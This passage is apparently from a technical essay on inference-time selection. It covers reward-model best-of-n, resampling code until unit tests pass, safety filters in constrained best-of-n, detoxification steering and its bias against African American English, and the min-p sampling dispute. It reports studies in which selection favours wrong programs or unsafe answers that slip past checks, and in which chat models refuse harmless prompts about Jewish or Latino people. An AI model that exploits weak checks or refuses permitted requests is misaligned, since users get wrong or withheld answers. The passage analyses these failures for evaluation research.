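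The developer still has to choose M, and the right value depends on how accurate the reward model is. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, instead adjust the strength of selection for each prompt by estimating how heavy-tailed the reward scores for its answers are. They report better results than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But a heavy tail may come from a few excellent answers or from large scoring errors, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

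*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes another variant, which scores each answer by the sum of its reward and its log-probability under the language model. This penalises unlikely answers, which the reward model may have had little training on.

### Resampling programs until the tests pass

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. A system can keep generating programs until one passes every test. Tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass, even though this method seems safer than relying on a reward model.

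Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, measured how often this happens on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They generated at least 50 programs per task with each model and accepted those that passed the original tests. They then ran the accepted programs on the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which they had not used for selection.

One task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a version that also converts each number to an integer, so it turns 0.5 into 0. The program passes the original tests, which contain only integers.

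#### Why weak models have more false positives

A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the larger suite. Across models, the share of false positives among accepted programs fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose.

Suppose a model writes a correct program for a task with probability c, and a wrong program that passes the tests with probability f. The first program to pass is correct with probability c/(c + f), however many attempts the model gets. Averaging this over all tasks gives the highest accuracy the model can reach by resampling. If a stronger model does better than that in one attempt, the weaker model cannot match it, however many times it resamples.

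Stroebl and colleagues report results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on HumanEval+. For this model, 58% of the tasks were easy and 42% were hard. It solved the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The original HumanEval tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On easy tasks, only 3.6% of the accepted programs are therefore wrong. On hard tasks, 63% are wrong, because the model rarely writes a correct program but often writes a wrong one that passes.

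#### A weak model with many attempts

The table uses these figures to compare the small model with a hypothetical stronger one that gets one attempt and is right 80% of the time. The tests again accept a quarter of the stronger model's wrong programs.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Passes the visible tests | Passes the hidden tests | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 66.9% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
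| Weak | 3 | 88.3% | 67.2% | 21.1% |
| Weak | 5 | 95.0% | 69.8% | 25.3% |
| Weak | 10 | 99.4% | 71.4% | 28.0% |
| Weak | Unlimited | 100% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Strong | 1 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% |

After three attempts, the weak model passes the visible tests more often than the strong one. On the hidden tests, the weak model's pass rate levels off at 71.6%, and more computation will not raise it to 80%. A developer who used the visible tests both to select programs and to compare models would choose the wrong model.

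Wrong programs also make up a growing share of those accepted, from about 16% with one attempt to 28% with ten. The share grows because the model solves the easy tasks almost at once, even though it gets no worse at any single task. Later attempts therefore go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right.

#### When a wrong program is costly

So far, we have treated accepting a wrong program as no worse than finding none. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is one attempt, and if it does ten times as much, the developer is better off not using the model.

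Stroebl and colleagues found much the same in real samples from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computation was not counted. With smaller penalties, the best limit varied a lot between models. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

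False positives, the programs that passed only the original tests, also had worse style, which neither set of tests measures. The researchers asked models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments. For every model and every rule, false positives broke the rule more often than correct programs did. Since resampling raises the share of false positives, it probably also worsens the average style of the code a developer receives.

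#### Faults in the hidden tests

The larger test suites also have faults. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because of a bug in the checking code. They dropped another 43 tasks across both benchmarks because some programs passed the added tests but failed the original ones.

Some of the remaining false positives are also debatable. One program raises an error on an empty list, while the hidden test requires it to return an empty list, and the task description may not specify which is right. But a program counts as correct if neither suite catches its bugs, so the true ceiling is lower than the measured one.

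The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are short. Current models would score higher, but the ceiling applies to any model whose accepted programs are sometimes wrong.

#### Adding tests

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports how much extra tests can help. On 257 programming problems, adding automatically generated tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. (Stroebl and colleagues' rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong, so the two are not directly comparable.)

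Suppose extra tests had the same proportional effect in the worked example, so that they let through 6.4% of wrong programs instead of 25%. The weak model's ceiling would rise from 72% to 87%, and it would overtake the strong model's single attempt after eight tries, whereas with the original tests it could not do so even after a million tries.

Extra tests can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but they may also reject correct ones. On one problem in the study, they removed 26 false positives but also failed three programs that had previously counted as correct. With resampling, rejecting a correct program is usually less serious than accepting a wrong one, because the system can generate another.

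### How a graded score and a pass/fail check differ

Sampling more answers can nearly always turn up one that a reward model scores higher, so the selected answer keeps changing, and its quality can fall below that of an answer sampled without selection. Unit tests treat all passing programs as equal, and the search ends at the first one. More attempts therefore can't lower accuracy below that of a single attempt, but they do add wrong programs that pass the tests and that someone may then use.

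Sriraman and Block's remedy, choosing at random from the top 1% of answers, effectively turns a reward model into a pass/fail check, because it accepts every answer above a threshold and ignores how far above it each one is. If a share p of answers passes, selection can make an answer at most 1/p times as likely as it was before selection. A pass/fail check is therefore not safe in itself, because if only one program in 1,000 passes, a rare bug that the tests miss can be 1,000 times as common among accepted programs as among all those generated.

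A developer using a reward model can reduce the damage by selecting less strongly. With unit tests, allowing fewer attempts leaves more tasks unsolved but doesn't make an accepted program for any given task more reliable; only better tests do. A developer who finds a missed bug can add a test for it, whereas correcting a reward model usually requires new training data and may not remove the error completely.

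Some systems combine the two by discarding answers that fail a check and returning the remaining one with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this design with a learned safety filter. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time when it samples 100 answers and 99% of the time when it samples 500. In the paper's experiments, unsafe answers became more common mainly because they outranked the safe ones, not just because more of them got through the filter.

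The same could happen with code. Suppose a system collects every program that passes the tests and returns the one a reward model scores highest. If the reward model gives shorter programs higher scores, and the shortest ones fail to handle an edge case that the tests don't cover, generating more programs will make the result worse. Stopping at the first program that passes would avoid this.

Wachi and colleagues also applied a version of Huang and colleagues' pessimistic weighting to the answers that pass the filter. The weighting limits how far the ranking can favour unsafe answers, but it can't remove the ones that passed the filter, and with some reward models it is no safer than choosing the highest-scoring answer.

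## Lowering toxicity scores during generation

A safety filter can fail by letting unsafe text through, as in Wachi and colleagues' experiments, or by rejecting harmless text. The harmless text it rejects may be mostly by or about particular groups of people, which an average score doesn't show. Much of the evidence dates from 2020 and 2021, when researchers tried to reduce toxicity (insults, slurs, threats and other abuse) in models such as GPT-2. These models imitated web text and were not trained to refuse requests, so researchers filtered the training data or steered the output with a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic.

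### Filtering and reweighting

The simplest way to steer is best-of-n sampling with the classifier as the metric. It fails when every candidate is toxic, which often happens after a toxic prompt.

PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, adjusts the model's internal activations before generating each token. It computes which change would make a small classifier rate the text as less toxic, takes a few small steps in that direction, then draws the token from the new probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues warn that these steps alone soon produce unrealistic text that fools the classifier, so PPLM also penalises KL divergence from the original model and blends the old and new probabilities. The method is slow. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) needed 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds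 for ordinary GPT-2.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, steered more than 30 times faster by reweighting the tokens directly. A smaller language model, trained on comments with toxicity labels, predicts the next token twice, once as if the text were toxic and once as if it were not. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a probability that the text is non-toxic if a given token comes next. The decoder then uses

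new probability ∝ model's probability × (probability of non-toxic)^ω

A larger ω steers generation more strongly. Human raters gave GeDi's text an average toxicity score of 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.45 for GPT-2 XL. They rated its linguistic quality at 3.44 out of 4, compared with 3.23 for GPT-2 XL. These averages cover 100 texts per model and are not broken down by dialect or subject.

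### The usual scorer

Most researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

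Gehman and colleagues built the standard benchmark on Perspective API. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The main score is the share of these prompts for which at least one continuation has a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, this was 48% even with non-toxic prompts. In a small check, the researchers' own judgments agreed with Perspective API on 88% of human-written texts and 80% of GPT-2's.

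Perspective API scores a text without information about who wrote it or to whom, and early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog, and Hartmann and colleagues report that a later version labelled 49% fewer of the benchmark's prompts as toxic. The service will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which nobody will be able to recompute the old scores.

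### Lower scores and more false alarms

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. One was an output filter that generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. The paper also tested PPLM and a model trained only on documents that Perspective API scored at 0.05 or less, which kept 22% of the data. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

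| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Training-data filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

The output filter used a separate classifier, not Perspective API, to select outputs. But that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset from Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective API, so the two probably make some of the same errors.

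Human ratings are better evidence, and they confirm that toxicity fell. At least three people rated each continuation, and the methods with lower Perspective API scores mostly had lower human toxicity scores too. But after the strongest interventions, most continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 were false positives. One, with a score of 0.90, describes a Belgian-style ale. Among continuations with scores above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the standard model and 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

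False positives make up a larger share of flagged texts after steering partly because toxic texts become rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of texts are toxic, about 10% of the flagged texts are harmless. If steering reduces toxic texts to 0.5% of the total, about 71% of the flagged texts are harmless, even though the classifier's error rates have not changed. Lowering the score further will then mostly remove harmless text.

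The raters saw little change in quality. Their scores for grammar and comprehensibility changed by at most 1 percentage point, and their scores for consistency with the prompt changed by at most 4 points. A developer who tracked only toxicity and fluency would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Worse predictions for some groups' language

Welbl and colleagues then measured log-loss on texts about and by different groups. The standard model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 per token. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both, but more for actresses. It also raised the loss more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans).

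Filtering also widened a gap between dialects. The standard model already predicted tweets in African American English (AAE) less well than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), the variety that researchers associate with white American writers.

These results come from filtering the training data, not from decoding. When the decoder simply returned the least toxic of four candidates, the loss rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token for every group, which looks harmless. But Welbl and colleagues prove that log-loss can miss severe bias in an output filter. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

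−ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about actresses. On a 200-token text, the loss rises by at most 18.4/200 ≈ 0.09 per token, yet the system would almost never write about an actress. A small gap in loss between groups therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large gap is evidence of it.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested decoding methods more directly in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied PPLM, GeDi and an output filter with ten candidates to GPT-2 Medium, and also trained the model further on non-toxic text. One test set paired non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English with versions of the same tweets in African American English (AAE), so differences in subject can't explain the results. Another contained 1,000 non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

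PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English (AAE) was about 3 times its perplexity on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased ω, which controls the strength of GeDi's steering, to an extreme setting, this ratio rose to almost 400. They used an ω of only 0.3 in their main perplexity comparison because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite. They selected the non-toxic tweets with Perspective API, so the test may understate the damage if the API wrongly excluded some harmless AAE tweets.

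Crowdworkers also compared the steered continuations with ordinary GPT-2's, for 50 prompts in each variety of English. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality in topic, fluency and style was consistently lower for AAE prompts. When judging topic, the crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. GeDi continued one AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Krause and colleagues had found no loss of quality with GeDi, but they used a larger model and greedy decoding, and they did not compare dialects. For prompts that mention minority identities, Xu and colleagues measured only perplexity, so their study doesn't show how much worse the continuations would look to a reader.

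### From biased labels to avoided words

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the classifiers' training data. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect.

Words for minorities are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones because much abuse targets minorities. If "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of harmless ones, then in a training set with equal numbers of each, 86% of the comments that contain the word are toxic. A classifier can then improve its accuracy by treating the word as a sign of abuse.

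Steering can turn this bias into a near-ban. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is continuing "My brother is" and the classifier rates the result with "gay" as 50% likely to be non-toxic.

| Next token | Model's probability | Classifier: non-toxic | ω = 0.3 | ω = 1 | ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tall | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.589 | 0.736 | 0.976 |
| gay | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.291 | 0.233 | 0.024 |
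| stupid | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.120 | 0.031 | 0.000 |

At GeDi's default ω of 30, the probability of "gay" would be about 3 in a billion.

An output filter can have the same effect with an even smaller bias. Suppose 30% of candidates contain the word, all candidates are equally harmless, and the classifier scores those with the word as very slightly more toxic. If the filter picks the lowest-scoring of ten candidates, its choice will contain the word only if all ten do, which happens about 6 times in a million.

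### Bias in current filters

GPT-2 is long obsolete. Developers now rely more on guard models, which screen prompts and answers, and on training models to refuse harmful requests. Recent studies find similar biases in these newer systems, though not in all of them.

Reward models, which shape much of this training, are one example. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less often on African American Language (another name for AAE) than on mainstream white English, and often gave African American Language lower scores.

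Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. The test cases included harmful and harmless texts with similar wording, such as a slur used in an attack and the same slur used to express solidarity. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the harmful texts from the harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

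The best recent evidence on English dialects concerns image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that one filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in Standard American English. A comparable number of typos did not have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the gap. The gap almost disappeared for Indian English.

Chat models can also refuse harmless prompts because of the group mentioned. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. An older Llama model refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Other groups got too little protection. For example, Airavata, a small Indian model, produced harmful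 text for 9% of the toxic prompts about mental disability.

Proprietary models treat groups differently too. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and three other models refused requests more often when a skinny speaker targeted a fat person than when the roles were reversed. Grok 4 showed no difference. Some developers may want this asymmetry, so it isn't necessarily a classifier error.

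These studies measure blocked prompts, refusals and preferences. They don't show whether current models have become worse at writing in AAE or about minorities, which is what the 2021 studies tested.

### Whether the loss is an acceptable price

One could accept some lost coverage in exchange for safety. A single slur in a children's app may do more harm than many clumsy sentences. Speakers of AAE also benefit from less toxic output. In Welbl and colleagues' human ratings, filtering the training data cut the toxicity of continuations of AAE prompts from 0.11 to 0.02, although these figures are rough because each setting had only 100 texts. Welbl and colleagues also think a language model should not use reclaimed slurs, even those that group members can safely use among themselves, because a model has no identity. Avoiding such words can therefore be a deliberate choice.

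That argument doesn't apply to harmless text, such as a travel guide that mentions gay bars. Xu and colleagues point out that AAE speakers might have to switch dialects to get good results, which other users would not have to do.

Filters may also block more harmless text than necessary. Across the 21 models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was practically uncorrelated with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with only 0.2% of harmful ones. This suggests that a better classifier or better training could reduce both errors, although lowering a given filter's threshold would still block more harmless text along with the toxic text.

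To find out what the trade is for a particular system, a developer could vary the strength of steering and measure four things at each setting:

- toxicity, as rated by people who include speakers of the dialects concerned
- the quality of answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention
- how often the output mentions each group, since log-loss can miss a group's disappearance
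- how much abuse of each group still gets through

Harm is harder to measure than refusal. The two automatic judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless prompts (r = 0.99) but much less on how often it complied with harmful ones (r = 0.36). Unless people check the results, we can therefore be less sure that a stricter filter reduces harmful answers than that it increases refusals of harmless prompts.

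If human-rated toxicity stops falling beyond some steering strength while answers to AAE prompts keep getting worse, steering more strongly only does harm. If a less biased classifier achieves the same toxicity with a smaller gap between dialects, the extra loss is avoidable. Where toxicity and coverage still fall together, someone has to decide how many worse answers to accept for each insult avoided. They can't settle this by measurement, and the people who would get the worse answers should have a say in it.

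## Tuning sampling settings on the benchmark: the min-p dispute

Steering strength is one of many settings that developers choose by comparing scores. Others, such as temperature, are single numbers, which leaves little room to exploit a metric's flaws. But scores also vary by chance, so if a developer tries many settings and reports the best one, its score will be partly due to luck. This problem is central to a dispute over min-p, a sampling method that Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) presented in *Turning Up the Heat*. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed the paper's evidence and concluded that min-p is no better than older samplers.

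### How min-p works

Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction m of the top token's:

keep token x if P(x) ≥ m · P(top token)

It then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend an m of 0.05 to 0.1. They illustrate the method with a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The table gives probabilities in percent, with cutoffs that match p = 0.9 and m = 0.1.

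| Next token | Temperature 1 | Top-p or min-p at temperature 1 | Temperature 3 | Top-p at temperature 3 | Min-p at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 98.3 | 100 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| sunlight | 1.3 | 0 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 19.1 |
| water | 0.1 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0 |
| sunshine | 0.1 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| a | 0.05 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| moisture | 0.05 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, both methods keep only "light". At temperature 3, the six tokens have a combined probability of only 54%, so top-p has to include many less likely tokens to reach 90%. Min-p keeps only two tokens because its cutoff is 3.44%, a tenth of the top token's 34.4% probability.

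Min-p also becomes more permissive as the temperature rises, though usually less than top-p does. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T, so min-p keeps a token if its original probability was at least mᵀ times the top token's. With m = 0.1, the cutoff is 10% of the top token's original probability at temperature 1, 1% at temperature 2 and 0.1% at temperature 3. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues), which proposes a rival method, describes min-p, top-k and top-p as extremely sensitive to temperature.

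### The benchmark results

Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows accuracy in percent. They put the standard error at 1 to 1.5 points.

| Temperature | GPQA: top-p | GPQA: min-p | GSM8K: top-p | GSM8K: min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
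| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy at high temperatures. But random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so min-p's result there at temperature 3 mostly shows that the model still gives a readable answer. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored 39.4%, higher than anything in the table. The pattern is the same for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Top-p and min-p both scored about 93% on GSM8K at temperature 0.7, but at temperature 3 top-p scored 0.1% and the best min-p setting scored 61%.

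Some of the paper's other figures are doubtful. It reports identical GSM8K scores for a 3-billion and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using min-p with m = 0.1 at temperatures of 1.5 and above, probably because of a copying error.

For creative writing, a language model judge compared each sampler's output with plain sampling at temperature 1. The best min-p setting won 56.5% of comparisons and the best top-p setting 51.3%, each with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

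### How trying more settings raises the best score

Schaeffer (2025) says in a blog post that the re-analysis began when a doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to believe that all samplers were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

Suppose two samplers are equally good at every setting, and each benchmark score has a standard error of 1 point. A developer tries 3 settings of one sampler and 30 of the other, then reports the best score for each. The expected maximum e(n), used earlier for best-of-n, is 0.85 for 3 tries and 2.04 for 30. The second sampler will therefore appear 1.2 points better on average and have the higher score 91% of the time (30/33). If both samplers get 30 tries, the average gap is zero, but both reported scores are still about 2 points too high on average.

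The calculation assumes independent errors, but settings tested on the same questions usually have correlated errors. If the correlation is 0.5, the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.85.

Metric bias carries over to new prompts, whereas a lucky setting's extra points disappear on average when someone tests it again.

For the creative writing test, Nguyen and colleagues list 17 runs with min-p and 9 with top-p. Four of the top-p runs were at temperature 1.5, where top-p won less than 25% of the time. If all 17 min-p runs had the same true win rate and independent errors, the best would exceed that rate by about 3.4 points. When they repeated the best min-p setting with a different random seed, its win rate fell from 56.5% to 52.9%. That is still above top-p's best, but the difference is within the margin of error.

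Chance can also explain an apparent advantage of min-p over greedy decoding. On GPQA, Llama 3.2 3B scored 27.2% with greedy decoding and 32.4% with its best min-p setting. Nguyen and colleagues present this difference as a sign that greedy decoding isn't always best. But the ten min-p scores, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5, average 29.2% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Sampling error on GPQA's 448 questions is about 2.1 points, so all ten settings could be equally good.

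Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the choice of creative writing scores in the min-p paper's main comparison. At temperature 1, the paper reported the higher of two min-p scores (52.0%, not 50.1%) but the lower of two top-p scores (50.1%, not 50.4%). There is no evidence that this was deliberate, and it made little difference, since using the higher score for both methods only reduces min-p's lead from 1.9 points to 1.6. Nguyen and colleagues reply that they had chosen to compare p values of 0.9 and 0.95, whereas the higher top-p score came from 0.98. They have since published the full list of scores.

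### The comparison with equal tuning

To give each sampler the same chance, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test on GSM8K. They used nine small open models, each with and without training to follow instructions, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. At each temperature they tried six cutoffs each for top-k, top-p and min-p, with three random seeds. For every N from 1 to 100, they picked N settings at random for each sampler, recorded the highest score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions.

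Schaeffer reported that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the test used the wrong prompt format for most models. The format came from their own public notebook, which they then corrected. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p was ahead on two Gemma 2 models.

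This is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best accuracy a developer can get on GSM8K, but much weaker evidence about how it performs at high temperatures. All the samplers turn into greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero, and many of the models got their best scores at low temperatures. The best scores would therefore differ little even if min-p were far better at temperature 2.

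GSM8K accuracy also doesn't measure variety, which is the main reason to raise the temperature. Nguyen and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's accuracy against the variety of its correct solutions, and min-p had the better trade-off. The equal-tuning test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't contradict this result. But the trade-off curve joins each sampler's best runs, so luck can raise it too.

### The first human study

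Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write stories at three temperatures, with a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" cutoff for each sampler. They recruited 70 people and excluded 16 who failed attention checks. The remaining 54 rated three stories per condition for quality and diversity, from 1 to 10. The paper reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in every condition and that the difference was statistically significant.

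The raters had also scored plain sampling, but the version of the paper that reviewers saw left out these scores, which made up a third of the data. Nguyen and colleagues added them to a table in the final version after Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out the omission.

The significance test pooled all the conditions, but going by the published averages, 90% of min-p's total lead over top-p came from the low-diversity ones. Its average lead was 3.2 points in those conditions and 0.37 in the high-diversity ones. In the low-diversity conditions, top-p used p = 0.1, which leaves only the top token whenever its probability is at least 10%. This is close to greedy decoding, and raters gave the resulting stories only about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

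Schaeffer and colleagues tested the high-diversity conditions separately, partly because Nguyen and colleagues had called the low-diversity settings experimental. The table shows min-p's average lead in standard deviations of the raters' score differences, with one-sided p-values in brackets. The leads are calculated from the published test statistics for 53 raters.

| Min-p compared with | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
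|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, quality | 0.05 (0.370) | 0.09 (0.260) | 0.43 (0.001) |
| Top-p, quality | 0.28 (0.023) | 0.16 (0.121) | 0.28 (0.025) |
| Plain sampling, diversity | 0.04 (0.378) | 0.26 (0.034) | 0.12 (0.201) |
| Top-p, diversity | 0.36 (0.006) | 0.20 (0.078) | 0.12 (0.195) |

Five of the twelve differences are significant at the 5% level, but only one remains significant after a correction for running twelve tests. That undermines the claim of a consistent advantage, but min-p could still have a small real advantage, because all twelve differences favour it and the correction is strict.

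A lucky set of stories would also produce this result. Everyone rated the same three stories per condition, so the tests show how much the result might change with different raters but not with different stories.

By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, however, more raters said in their written comments that they preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p, and min-p was only slightly more popular than top-p.

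### The second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new study. They say the software in the first study applied temperature after removing tokens, which weakens the effect of the cutoff. In that order, both methods in the rainbow example would keep only "light" at any temperature. The new study applied temperature first, used one full story per condition and told raters to penalise incoherence. The table shows its quality ratings. The study's averages are consistent with 30 raters.

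| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p's quality scores largely follow the mᵀ rule. They are between 7.3 and 7.6 when the cutoff is at least 1% of the top token's original probability, fall to about 6 at cutoffs of 0.25% and 0.1%, and drop to 1.27 at 0.0125%. Min-p therefore works at higher temperatures than top-p, but it also fails once it admits enough unlikely tokens.

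The order of operations can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because plain sampling removes no tokens and so isn't affected by the order. Yet its quality score at temperature 3 was about 1 in the second study, while raters in the first gave a 7 or 8 to one of its stories that had many nonsensical sentences. The new instructions may explain some of the difference. The software may also have removed unlikely tokens by default in the first study, but neither paper reports this.

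Both sides now agree that min-p degrades more slowly at high temperatures, but still scores lower there than it can at ordinary ones. They disagree about whether the slower degradation matters. Schaeffer and colleagues see no advantage for someone who wants the best quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues cite a team that used min-p at temperature 1.5 to generate training data for AI agents, because it produced more varied examples with less loss of accuracy.

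Nguyen and colleagues report a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p 0.05 at temperature 2, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the published data. A score of 7.80 would be the highest for diversity in the study, though with quality about 1.5 points lower. If the score was 5.80, this setting did worse than min-p at temperature 1 on both diversity and quality.

Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, because the count came from a text search with many false matches. Reviewers had cited this figure in the paper's favour, and Schaeffer (2026) complains that the conference had no way to reconsider its decision afterwards.

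### What equal budgets and separate data can fix

A comparison is fairer if researchers test the same number of settings for every sampler, choose the best settings on one set of prompts and report scores on another. This keeps settings that did well by chance on the first set from inflating the reported scores, provided nobody has used the second set for tuning.

Equal tuning budgets are still necessary because some settings really are better than others. Suppose the settings' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of the 1-point standard error. The best-scoring of 30 settings then has a true score 1.44 points above average, compared with 0.60 for the best-scoring of 3. On new prompts, the sampler with 30 tries would still lead by more than 0.8 points, entirely because of the extra tuning.

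Giving each sampler the same number of runs can still be unfair. Four of top-p's nine creative writing runs used a temperature where it hardly works, so it effectively had five. Developers also have to decide whether to compare samplers at the same temperature, at the same level of diversity or at their best settings. Min-p looks very good when the temperature is the same, but ordinary when each sampler uses its best settings.

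None of this helps if the metric is wrong. The raters who gave 7 or 8 to an incoherent story might well have rated another one just as highly. A developer who tuned every sampler equally on their ratings could choose settings that produce incoherent text, and new stories rated the same way would seem to confirm those settings.

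## What an audit with fixed metrics can establish

New prompts do not reveal a faulty metric, and this is as much a problem for an auditor as for a developer. Typically, an auditor runs a system on a set of prompts, scores the outputs with a fixed scoring set, and infers that the system is about as good in use as its scores suggest. The inference has three premises:

- The metrics track quality on this system's outputs.
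- Nobody fitted the system to the metrics.
- Users get the same decoding settings that the auditor tested.

The prompts also have to resemble the ones people really use, but that is true of any test.

### Testing the premises

Evidence that a metric tracks quality usually comes from systems other than the one being audited, and a metric that is accurate for most systems can still be badly wrong for one. In the 2025 translation competition, a GPT-4.1 judge gave 75 points to Egyptian Arabic translations that people rated at 3. Scoring more outputs would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct this kind of mistake.

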